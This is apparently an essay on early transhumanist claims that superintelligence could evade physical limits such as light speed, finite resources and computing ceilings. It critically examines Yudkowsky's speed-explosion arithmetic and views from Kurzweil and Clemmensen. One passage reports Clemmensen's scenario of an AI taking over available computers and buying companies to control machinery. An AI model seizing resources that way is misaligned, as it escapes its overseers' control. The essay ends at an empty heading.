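# Superintelligence and the limits of physics in early transhumanist thought: faster-than-light travel, time travel and unlimited resources

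## What did the Singularity mean to transhumanists in the 1990s?

Transhumanism is the view that people can use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death, and that they should be free to try. In the 1990s a few hundred transhumanists, most of them writing to one another over the early internet, discussed the prospect that machines far more intelligent than any human would arrive within a few decades. They called this turning point the Singularity. Some also supposed that such a machine would soon travel faster than light, visit the past, or draw on matter and computing power without practical limit, all of which known physics seems to forbid. Not all of them meant the same thing by "Singularity", and the differences bear on how much each of them expected physics to constrain what came afterwards.

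### The Extropians and SL4

The biologist Julian Huxley appears to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957. In the 1970s and 1980s, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), there were scattered groups interested in life extension, space colonies or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), but they had no unified outlook. Max More, a philosophy graduate who had emigrated from Britain to California, supplied a unified outlook. He and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, with a print run of 50 copies according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). The title was a new word, meant as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information,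 order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The Extropians' principles included "Boundless expansion", and most Extropians were libertarians who wanted little or no government.

A mailing list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994. When McClellan (1995) profiled the group in *The Tomorrow People* for the British newspaper the *Observer*, the institute still had only about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the list. The magazine reached more people, and Goertzel credited it with several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

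More told McClellan that he published only what seemed to him scientifically possible. "Our ideas don't require any new physics to work," he said. Yet the magazine covered time travel and "traversable wormholes and interstellar travel". This did not directly contradict More's rule, since physicists had derived wormholes (hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space) from Einstein's equations, but the rule still allowed a good deal of speculation.

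Several members of this group matter for the argument about physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians list as a teenager in 1996, and *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (Evans, 2022) calls him the wunderkind. Anders Sandberg was then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Bostrom remembered him as a walking encyclopedia. Hal Finney was a programmer and cryptographer. Robin Hanson, later an economist, wanted to set up markets for betting on open scientific questions, and he became the group's most persistent critic of sudden-takeoff stories. John K Clark wrote to the list and later to SL4. The list also argued over ideas from two older scientists. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to succeed humanity. Frank Tipler, a physicist, argued that a civilisation in a collapsing universe might perform infinitely many computations before the end.

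Bostrom wrote that the quality of the list varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought its best exchanges were well ahead of anything in print. He was not a neutral judge, since he belonged to the same circle and in 1998 co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism a more academic standing.

In March 1999 Yudkowsky started a restricted list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. Its charter, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, excluded futuristic debate and limited discussion to practical efforts. SL4 came next, and the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", after Yudkowsky's argument that most people cannot think coherently about a future technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of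 How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as the offshoot for the most shocking material, especially artificial general intelligence. In July 2000 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened, with Yudkowsky as a research fellow. According to SL4's chat page from about 2004, its regulars still overlapped considerably with those of the Extropians' chat room.

### From Good's explosion to Vinge's horizon

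In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass every human at every intellectual task would also be better than humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

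Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up the idea in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the Singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and "our old models must be discarded". He saw four ways to get there:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
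- the link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

All but the last of these depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge extrapolated from that trend and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He based his expectation of upheaval on how fast animals, humans and machines could solve problems. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, since it has to try each variation out in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such mental trials much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people had thought might come only in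 "a million years" (if ever) would then "likely happen in the next century".

On a modest reading, that prediction concerns only pace, with faster minds doing a million years of work in a century and arriving at technologies that human engineers would have reached anyway. The words "if ever" also allow a bolder reading, in which those minds achieve things humans never would have. Vinge did not choose between the two. In his happiest scenario, he offered immortality, then qualified it as a lifetime as long as people could make the universe survive. He thus accepted that the end of the universe would limit life, but hinted that someone might delay that end.

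Vinge was firmer about the difference between a fast mind and a better one. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and something more than that "strong superhumanity". He gave the example of a dog's mind, which, however much it was sped up, might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight. He believed that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, but admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like. This admission mattered later because, if nobody can describe how such a mind thinks, it is difficult to argue either that a given feat is beyond it or that it is not.

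Vinge also thought the Singularity might not happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, or philosophers such as John Searle might be right that machines cannot think. In either case, he wrote, hardware performance would level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work. People would have powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

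### One word, several meanings

Among the Extropians, the meaning of "Singularity" shifted. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues described technological progress as a feedback loop in which a new technology supports more people, and more brains produce the next technology sooner. They expected the loop to slow as it neared "fundamental limits" such as the speed of light and Planck's constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects). On this account, the Singularity is the moment when progress is fastest. It happens once, and physical limits slow growth afterwards. The FAQ survives in a later compilation that includes the compiler's own additions, so some of it may not date from the 1990s.

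The same text also describes Vinge's usage, in which the Singularity is a horizon, the time beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Krieger and colleagues pointed out that such a horizon moves with the observer. This definition of the Singularity implies nothing about the limits of physics.

Yudkowsky's version had an infinity in it. In an email of 28 November 1996 to a technologist whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, compressed the case into six lines. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once the computers are themselves the researchers, what counts is eighteen *subjective* months, that is, eighteen months as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes a year and a half. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, then four and a half, and so on:

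18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, at the end of which, in his words, "computing power goes to infinity". To estimate the date, he assumed that a human brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that computers of the day managed 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about seventeen doublings, or some twenty-five years. Adding the final three years gives his figure of approximately 2025.

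The Extropian FAQ used nearly the same quantities, with 10^17 bits a second for the brain and about 2 × 10^12 for the computers that could be bought in 1998 for the cost of one engineer. But it assumed a doubling every two years and gave 2035 as the most common guess, which was close to the other account's date. The two accounts differed on what would happen after machines caught up with people. In one, growth slows as it nears the limit set by the speed of light, while in the other nothing stops it.

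Yudkowsky may not have meant the infinity as literally as the arithmetic suggests. In the same email he called his arguments "actually totally implausible". They were too optimistic, he wrote, because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. He was joking, but he conceded that exponential growth runs into limits and suggested that an intelligent process might find a way around limits that stop an unintelligent one. Ten days earlier he had announced a longer treatment, the web essay "Staring into the Singularity", telling the list that its purpose was to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than human (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*).

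Others on the list doubted the claim of incomprehensibility. They discussed Vinge's concept for two weeks in September 1998, with Vinge taking part. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) starts from Finney's question of whether posthumans (the beings transhumanists expected to succeed humanity) would be understandable at all. The meaning of "Singularity" has since shifted again. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers observed that people now often use the term for Good's intelligence explosion itself.

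### Superintelligence, Powers and seed AI

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, from physics to diplomacy. A program that can only play chess is not a superintelligence, even if it beats every grandmaster.

The Extropians had a stronger word, Power, for a superintelligence so far above humans that they could not follow its methods even while watching. Humans observing a Power would be like a dog that sees its owner pick up a telephone and then sees a taxi arrive, but cannot connect the two events. The term comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature differ between regions of the galaxy. Ships can travel faster than light in the outer regions, and the Powers live in the outermost, so the Extropians took the word from a setting that already linked superintelligence with faster-than-light travel.

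Yudkowsky proposed to reach the Singularity through seed AI. Goertzel, who had exchanged ideas with him and thought the Extropian creed resembled a religion, described this as writing a moderately intelligent program that can modify its own code, then letting it make itself smarter and smarter. For example, the program might spend a night rewriting the routine it uses to search its memory. It would run faster in the morning and spend the next night improving the routine it uses to write code, which would make the third night's work better still. Human programmers would only need to write the first version. The idea appealed to Yudkowsky because he thought such a machine could then work out nanotechnology, life extension and the rest on humanity's behalf.

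### Hard problems and forbidden ones

Much of what the Extropians hoped for was very difficult but not forbidden by physics. Nobody in the 1990s could manufacture useful machines to atomic precision, but living cells run on molecular machinery, and Krieger and colleagues took that as proof that such machines were possible. The remaining problems were in engineering, which more intelligence can plausibly speed up. The speed of light, the conservation of energy and the arrow of time are different because they limit every design. In Einstein's special relativity, a body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has the energy *mc*²/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At 99 per cent of *c* this is about seven times the body's energy at rest, and at 99.99 per cent about seventy-one times. It grows without bound as *v* approaches *c*, so a better engine can only bring the body closer to *c*.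 Conservation of energy means that no isolated machine can give out more energy than it holds. The arrow of time is partly statistical. The laws that govern single particles work almost equally well in both directions of time, but disordered arrangements outnumber ordered ones so heavily that in practice a smashed cup never reassembles itself.

A cleverer designer cannot get past a physical limit such as the speed of light as long as the law behind it holds. But physical laws are generalisations from observation, and physicists have had to revise them before, as Einstein revised Newton's. Anyone who expected a superintelligence to achieve faster-than-light travel therefore had to expect the law to be wrong, incomplete, or open to an exception that every human physicist had missed.

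## What did they claim a superintelligence could do to physics?

Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky, Dan Clemmensen and Ray Kurzweil described what a superintelligence might do with the physical world. Their mildest claim was that it would do everything the laws of physics allow, however difficult. A bolder claim was that it would use loopholes, such as wormholes or other unusual arrangements of matter or space that known theory does not clearly rule out. The boldest was that it would change the laws themselves, or leave the universe where they apply. The same writer could be certain of one claim and only speculate about another, sometimes within a few pages.

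### Everything that physics allows

Clemmensen (1996), who later wrote to SL4, made the mild claim most plainly. In *Paths to the Singularity*, he predicted that soon after the Singularity "anything that is possible within the laws of physics will be achievable" and everything knowable would be known. He lost the essay, dated 20 April 1996, but the writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and reposted it to SL4 in January 2002.

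The essay starts with an entity only modestly cleverer than the cleverest human, made up of software on the internet and one or more people working together. Within a few hours it would rewrite its own programs to make the best use of every computer it could reach. It would then gain control of physical machinery by buying companies and ordering machine tools. Clemmensen thought a manager of human intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this step, but that the entity might need only hours. He wrote that the curve of progress would be steeper than an exponential but "not actually a mathematical singularity", so progress would not become literally infinite, as it did in Yudkowsky's sum of ever-shorter doublings from the same year.

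He called the end product S and declined to predict its behaviour. He argued that S could reach any goal consistent with physics, so a forecast would depend on its motives, which nobody could know. As an example, he suggested that if S wanted as much computing power as possible, it might turn the Sun into a neutron star and compute with neutrons instead of atoms. Neutron stars are extremely dense objects that some massive stars leave behind. He estimated that such a computer would run a million to a billion times faster than one of the same mass made of atoms, partly because signals would travel shorter distances.

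Simple arithmetic supports part of this estimate. The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, and a neutron star of the same mass would be about 24 kilometres across. Light would cross the neutron star in about 80 microseconds instead of 4.6 seconds, which is nearly five orders of magnitude faster. The rest of the estimate depends on neutron hardware switching faster than atomic hardware, and Clemmensen gave no design for it. Nobody knows whether neutron matter can store and process information controllably. So although Clemmensen kept within the laws of physics and treated the speed of light as a real constraint on his machine, he was guessing at what those laws permit.

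The phrase "within the laws of physics" also rules out less than it seems to. Clemmensen wrote that S would understand the laws, but did not claim that humans already do. If the true laws permit wormholes, S would have wormholes, and Clemmensen's claim would include faster-than-light travel. Someone who accepted only this mild claim could still expect almost anything, depending on how complete they thought the physics of 1996 was.

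Yudkowsky's remark about costs came later that year, when members of the Extropians list were debating what it would cost to revive a cryonics patient. He answered that the cost was zero, because any technology able to repair a frozen body could as easily grow a new one, and because after the Singularity "all costs at that point are effectively zero". Others objected under the heading "Singularity-worship". In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied on 2 December that he had only been trying to end an unnecessary thread. He wrote that reviving frozen patients was a "post-Singularity" problem that people could leave to the Powers or to "merely smarter humans". He saw no use in discussing anything set in a world with transhumans, since "They'll solve it in seconds."

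"Effectively" can mean that the cost is too small to matter to a civilisation that commands the energy of a star, whereas a cost of exactly zero would mean growing bodies without using any energy or matter. Feeding a person to the age of twenty takes about 6 × 10^10 joules, and the Sun gives out about six million billion times as much every second. Growing new bodies for a few hundred cryonics patients would use a negligible share of that energy and break no law of physics. The remark shows that Yudkowsky expected enormous wealth, but it is weak evidence that he expected unlimited resources, because he made it in passing to stop an argument about something else.

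Yudkowsky (1998) later made a claim that sounds much more drastic. *Singularity Analysis*, a set of what he called educated guesses about life after the Singularity, listed three foundations of human life that a superintelligence would "definitely" eliminate: evolution, game theory (by which he meant competition between agents, and the social emotions that come from it) and "macroscopic physics". He found macroscopic physics, the behaviour of everyday objects, "hideously wasteful". A short calculation gives the path of a thrown basketball, yet septillions of particles take part in tracing it. A superintelligence would use that calculation to simulate the basketball and turn the rest of the matter into computers. He put the gain at an octillion teraflops, or 10^39 operations a second.

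This proposal leaves the laws of physics unchanged. The particles in the new computer obey the same quantum mechanics as the particles in the ball, and only their arrangement differs. Like Clemmensen's claim about the neutron star, it is about using matter better.

Kurzweil, an inventor known for reading machines and speech-recognition software, also used strong language for a mild idea. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk that the website Edge published in November 2002, he argued that intelligence would "trump cosmology" (Kurzweil, 2002). He complained that cosmologists treated intelligence as a bit of froth with no effect on the fate of the universe. His counterexample was that asteroids have struck the Earth many times and changed the course of evolution, but a civilisation with good enough rockets will see the next large one coming and destroy it, without any change to how gravity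 works.

Kurzweil then generalised, saying that intelligence would manipulate natural laws in such a "supremely sublime and subtle way" that it "effectively overrules" them, though it would not literally repeal them. The asteroid example supports this only in part, because better engineers can choose among more of the outcomes that the laws permit but still cannot produce any that the laws exclude. Kurzweil went further when he said that machinery at very small scales could "create any outcome" a civilisation decided on. That follows from his argument only if he meant any *permitted* outcome, which he did not specify.

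### Loopholes in known physics

*Extropy* covered wormholes and time travel, and Moravec speculated about computers that would send their results back in time. None of this required a new law of physics, because general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has solutions that contain wormholes and solutions that contain paths into the past. Exploring a solution also doesn't commit anyone to predicting that it will be built. The magazine's interest shows that its readers thought such things worth discussing, but not that they believed a superintelligence would achieve them.

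Yudkowsky seems to have gone further in 1996, although the evidence is second-hand. On 12 December, Clark (1996) replied to one of his posts on the Extropians list. According to Clark, Yudkowsky had said he was certain that faster-than-light travel and picotechnology were possible, and that within fifteen years somebody would build a quantum computer (a machine that exploits quantum effects to solve some problems far faster than an ordinary computer). Clark asked him to elaborate.

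Picotechnology would mean engineering at the scale of a trillionth of a metre, about a hundredth of the width of an atom, so the engineer would be working inside atoms instead of arranging them. Nobody knows how to build stable structures that small out of ordinary matter. Faster-than-light travel contradicts special relativity, unless there is a shortcut through space itself. Anyone who is certain that both are possible is therefore relying on physics that nobody has established.

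Clark was paraphrasing a view he disagreed with, and his wording may be firmer than Yudkowsky's. He also attributed to Yudkowsky only the belief that faster-than-light travel was possible, not that it would come soon or that a superintelligence was sure to achieve it. But Clark put the question to him directly on a public list, where a serious misquotation would have been easy to correct. The tone was also friendly, and Clark said that he liked arrogant people and was one himself.

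Clark gave a 30 per cent chance that anyone would build a quantum computer in fifteen years, and only a 60 per cent chance that the laws of physics allowed such a machine. His fallback was building with single atoms, an idea popularised by the engineer K. Eric Drexler that most people would have called science fiction. Clark saw a 40 per cent chance that "we'll have to settle for old fashioned Drexler style Nanotechnology".

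Yudkowsky's confidence in quantum computing turned out to be better placed than Clark's doubt. In 1998, experimenters ran simple algorithms on machines with two quantum bits. This success does not justify similar confidence about faster-than-light travel, which the best-tested theory suggested was impossible. In 1996, physicists already had a well-tested theory, quantum mechanics, that predicted how a quantum computer would behave. The open question was whether anyone could keep errors under control, and Clark himself cited recent progress on error correction as encouraging.

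Two years later, in 1998, Yudkowsky sounded less sure about the speed of light. While discussing how a superintelligent mind might rebuild itself from scratch instead of altering itself step by step, he remarked that gradual change seems to be built into the universe itself, "which requires that objects have sublight velocities instead of teleporting (except in special cases)". He did not explain the special cases, but he treated the light-speed limit as a general fact about the world.

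Kurzweil gave the most detailed version of the loophole claim, and he labelled it more carefully than anyone else. He first ruled out quantum entanglement. Experiments on entangled particles show correlations that appear instantly over any distance, and some people hoped to use them to send messages. Kurzweil pointed out that the experiments produce randomness at the far end, while communicating intelligence requires information. If the speed of light is a real barrier and there are no shortcuts, he said, intelligence will spread slowly.

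He then offered a conjecture. Extra dimensions or wormholes might provide shortcuts, and "supremely intelligent technologies and beings" would find and master any that exist. In that case intelligence could fill the whole universe within 300 years. Kurzweil got the figure by extrapolation. Computing capacity, he said, was growing by a factor of at least 10^3 every decade, so thirty decades would multiply it by

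(10^3)^30 = 10^90

He compared this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the matter in the universe represents about 10^90 bits. The comparison is loose because it sets a growth factor beside a number of bits. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes growth will continue at the same pace until it has used every particle in the universe, which is possible only if every particle is within reach. Light travels only 300 light years in 300 years, and our galaxy alone is about 100,000 light years across. The 300-year figure therefore depends on the wormholes, and the trend in computing doesn't make them any more likely.

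Kurzweil said twice that he was speculating. His confident claim was that if there are ways around the speed of light, a sufficient intelligence will find them. Few of his critics would need to dispute that claim. The disagreement is over whether the universe contains a usable shortcut, which greater intelligence cannot change.

He also made a forecast that did not rely on any shortcut around the speed of light. He thought that engineering below the scale of atoms would run into a barrier, which would push the expansion of intelligence outwards into space. (The published talk swaps the prefixes for these scales, using "femto" for trillionths of a metre and "pico" for the smaller unit.) He expected intelligence to come close to saturating the matter and energy in and around the solar system within about 200 years, which is a very ambitious timescale.

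### Changing the laws or leaving them behind

In *Singularity Analysis* Yudkowsky drew up a list of sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone, or at least leave the human world standing. He called them Zone Barriers, after the regions of the galaxy in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Some came from novels and some from arguments on mailing lists, and he gave each a rough probability in words. Five of them depend on unusual assumptions about the physical world:

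| Scenario | What it assumes | Yudkowsky's label |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The universe is a poor home for superintelligences and is easy to leave | Moderate probability |
| The Archive | Computing power and memory are infinite, so each person's earlier selves can go on running | Low probability |
| The simulation | Our world is a program that someone else is running | Slightly plausible |
| The Embrace of Tides | Superintelligences like strong gravity, and in the end dive into black holes | Slightly plausible |
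| Zones of Thought | The highest minds can work only at the edge of the galaxy | Not plausible |

The highest label he gave anything on the list was "moderate." He gave it to only one other scenario, in which a superintelligence becomes certain that no goal has any value and stops acting.

In the Leakage scenario, any superintelligence immediately "leaks out" of the universe. It might leave a few remarkable artefacts behind, but the human world would otherwise be unaffected. Yudkowsky connected this with Bostrom's idea that superintelligences and humans might not compete for the same resources. Leaving the universe would be an extreme way to avoid competing.

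The scenario requires the universe to be both inhospitable and easy to escape. Yudkowsky called this combination moderately probable, which committed him to giving easy escape at least the same probability, since two conditions together cannot be more probable than either one alone. He named no mechanism for escape, and it is hard to see what evidence could have supported the estimate. He did not accept every such idea, and in the same list he dismissed Vinge's zones as something he could not imagine "outside of science fiction".

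Leakage would also explain why astronomers see no trace of older civilisations: they might have left the universe as soon as they were clever enough. Kurzweil argued instead that a civilisation only slightly older than ours on the cosmic scale would have had millions of years to fill its part of the universe with visible activity, and that if the speed of light is no barrier, this activity should have reached us from anywhere. Since we see none, he inferred that humans are probably the first such civilisation. The lack of visible civilisations fits both explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

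Yudkowsky was much less certain whether superintelligences would still need matter. He thought their treatment of humanity would depend on three things: whether they still cared about efficiency and needed atoms, or had an infinite or at least adequate supply of power; whether they valued humans; and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". If they neither needed atoms nor valued humans, people would probably keep their own atoms or even get all the computing capacity they wanted. On his account, physical limits could decide whether humanity survived, because a mind with unlimited resources would have no reason to take anyone else's.

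He reported excellent arguments on both sides of all three, which changed "on a monthly basis", and concluded that he did not have the vaguest idea of the answer. He was also undecided about how far self-improvement would go. Depending on whom one asked, it might continue for ever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at a level unimaginably far above the human. In 1996 he had written that computing power "goes to infinity", but by 1998 he treated this as one of three possibilities.

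*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes four kinds of person who might work towards the Singularity. One expects only very fast economic growth and an end to poverty and hunger. Another expects the whole mass of the planet to be turned into tiny computers, with each human living in a private paradise inside them. A third believes that every human will become a Power "with their own wormhole network of Universes", and a fourth thinks that nobody can predict anything. Yudkowsky argued that all four should spend their efforts in about the same way. He did not claim the wormhole network as his own view or give it a probability, but he evidently expected his readers to recognise the idea without an explanation.

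The phrase claims more than the wormhole loophole. A network of universes for each person would also require either other universes that already exist and can be reached, or a way to make new ones. Physicists had speculated since the 1980s about creating a universe in a laboratory, so even this idea had some connection with published theory, but none of them had shown that anyone could create such a universe or travel to it.

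In the same document, under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky also hoped for endless growth for every human being, "not for a billion years, or ten-to-the-billionth years, but forever". An unending life needs an unending supply of usable energy, or some way of living on less and less of it. He accepted that this future might be unattainable. The most common reason he mentioned was that superintelligences might have no particular fondness for humans, so he saw their goals as the main danger, rather than the universe running down.

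The practical programme did not require any of this, including faster-than-light travel. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, defined the goal as at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent a catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". He wanted to reach it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

### Ultratechnology, ontotechnology and shock levels

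Yudkowsky called very powerful technology "ultratechnology". In the *Principles* he joked that doing something by pressing a button is technology, doing it by chanting a spell is magic, and doing something "really cool" by pressing a button is ultratechnology. The joke reflected a rule that Singularitarians should treat the Singularity as a natural event with technological causes, whatever private religious meaning they gave it. The rule restricted the means but not the results, so it would allow even a button that opened a door to another universe.

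"Ontotechnology" is a more specific term for technology that would change the basic laws or constituents of reality instead of working within them. The word draws on ontology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists. Its first use remains untraced. It is safer to treat the term as a description of the boldest claims than as a name shared by the Extropians or the members of SL4.

A related expression appears in *Singularity Analysis*, where Yudkowsky wrote, half in jest, of an "ontological substratum of thought", a stuff that minds would use up by thinking. He called it eganite, apparently after the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. He used it to give Vinge's zones some rationale, suggesting that beings at the centre of the galaxy had consumed the local supply, so that nobody else could think there. Eganite also appears in a scenario in which superintelligences stay on Earth, "with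 brains extending into an infinite supply of eganite". He rated both scenarios "not plausible", so he was playing with the idea of a hidden layer of reality that minds could exploit, rather than predicting one.

Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels ranks people's reactions to future technology, though it has sometimes been used to rank how advanced a forecast is. It runs from zero, for people comfortable with the technology they already have, to four, which includes the Singularity, Powers and Jupiter-sized computers. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". It suggested that they had probably chosen correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. The notice added that it did not endorse any level as "correct", and that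 careful wording could move people up the scale. A person can therefore reach level four by getting used to an idea, without learning anything about whether physics permits it.

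## How did they argue that physical limits would not hold?

To support claims about wormholes, infinite computing power and escape from the universe, posters on the Extropians list argued that known physical limits would not hold. They appealed to the arithmetic of machines that speed up their own development, the burden of proof, the history of physics, and the gap between human minds and greater ones. Yudkowsky made most of these arguments, usually in a few lines in the middle of an exchange. He seldom stated his premises, so a fair test has to start by supplying them.

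### The speed explosion

The arithmetic comes from "Staring into the Singularity", the web essay that Yudkowsky announced in November 1996. Sandberg, who linked to it from his own site, called it "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating". Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quoted its central lines. They contain the sum of ever-shorter doublings from Yudkowsky's email of the same month, but with two years for the first doubling instead of eighteen months. Chalmers called this the "speed explosion" and traced it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence. It rests on four premises:

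1. Researchers who think at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers.
2. When the researchers are programs, doubling the speed of the computers doubles the speed of the research.
3. Each doubling takes as much thought as the one before.
4. The doublings never run out.

The intervals then add up to a finite time:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times faster and about a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are about a million times faster, and infinitely many more doublings have to fit into the remaining two minutes. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the quantity is finite on every date, but in the speed explosion the doubling time shrinks. At the end of each step, the speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting value,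 where *t* is the number of years since human equivalence. This expression has no finite value at *t* = 4.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must lie in the premises. If something caps the speed of computers at a billion times the starting level, the series stops after about thirty doublings and the speed stays flat from then on. Sandberg drew that curve for the list in October 1997, a faster-than-exponential rise "suddenly turning" horizontal at the limits set by physics. Speed would then never become infinite, but the upheaval would still come, since thirty doublings take less than four years. Chalmers similarly wrote that the process cannot go on indefinitely if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, but that machines might still push speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible. He added that human brains are probably nowhere near those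 limits.

The speed explosion argument can't show that physical limits will fail, because it reaches infinity only with its fourth premise, that speed has no limit.

The second premise is also doubtful, because research is not all thinking. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years, one spent thinking and one spent on work that faster thought does not shorten, such as building a factory or waiting for a chemical process to finish. The thinking time halves with each doubling, but the other work still takes a year, so the intervals between doublings shrink from 2 years to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, approaching one year. Speed then doubles about once a year, which is exponential growth at twice the original rate, and never becomes infinite.

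The third premise fails if the easy improvements come first. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes only half as much again, the intervals run 2, 1.5, 1.125 and add up to eight years, so the infinity comes back. The following totals, in years since human equivalence, show how far the result depends on such details:

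| Doublings | Speed | All work speeds up | One year in two never speeds up | Each doubling takes twice the thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 × | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 × | 3.5 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 × | 3.75 | 5.88 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 × | 3.996 | 12.0 | 20 |

A defender could answer that machines will also shorten the slow year, perhaps with molecular equipment that builds a factory in hours. The doubling time would then fall toward a few hours, and the world would change beyond recognition within weeks, but growth would still be exponential. A signal needs some time to cross even a factory the size of a molecule, so the intervals can shrink to zero only if the size of factories does too, or if signals travel faster than light.

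Exponential growth need not be dramatic. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent, which grows exponentially without ever making its owner unimaginably rich. The rate of growth matters, and believers in rapid change have a stronger case there. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviewed the growth models proposed by then and concluded that even small increasing returns, where each advance makes the next come disproportionately sooner, tend to produce radical growth. This is a good reason to take very fast change seriously, but a growth equation doesn't account for the speed of light unless someone includes it.

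Members of the list attacked the premises immediately. On 18 November 1996 Eugene Leitl rejected the statement that computer power doubles every two years. He thought the industry had already reached "the saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising, and would have to wait for nanotechnology. The doubling has held up better since then than he expected. In September 1998 Hanson questioned the link between the number of researchers and the rate of progress. He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled the following year. His evidence concerns more researchers, whereas the essay was about faster ones, and a thousand people working in parallel are not equivalent to one person with a thousand times as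 long to think. Even so, it counts against the idea that the rate of improvement is simply proportional to the amount of thought.

Damien Sullivan, then at the California Institute of Technology, observed in the same discussion that the feedback was already happening. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably couldn't have designed the current chips without the earlier ones. The result so far was exponential growth, and Sullivan wrote "I don't see why" of the idea that the next step would be explosive instead.

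Yudkowsky replied to Hanson within hours and conceded most of the point. He said the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. It did "not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified continuing the doubling forever. He defended it as a minimum case, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He was no less confident in the outcome. He thought that, given a human brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI of transhuman ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

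Yudkowsky's own replacement for the speed argument, in *Singularity Analysis*, was more cautious. He considered how far a seed AI could get by rewriting its own code. The process continues if each gain produces another at least as large, and otherwise dies away. He treated the hardware as fixed in the short term, or at most as large as the whole internet, so this version assumes a physical limit from the start and does not support the idea that computing power goes to infinity.

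Yudkowsky's later blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel had much faster computers. Under the old argument, a tenfold gain in speed would cut the doubling time from eighteen months to 1.8. Yudkowsky expected about seventeen months because, as far as he knew, computing speed was not holding the engineers back. By the time Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky had marked the 1996 essay "obsolete".

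Hutter raised a different difficulty, which would remain even if computing speed went to infinity. He imagined a society of minds running inside a computer. If extra computing power sped up them and their surroundings equally, the minds would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down and finally stop. People outside could record the activity and study it in slow motion, with a growing lag, until their recorders could no longer keep up. They might then see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that perhaps nobody would observe one. As with Kurzweil's shortcuts, greater speed would only bring forward discoveries that were already possible.

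### The Continuing Challenge

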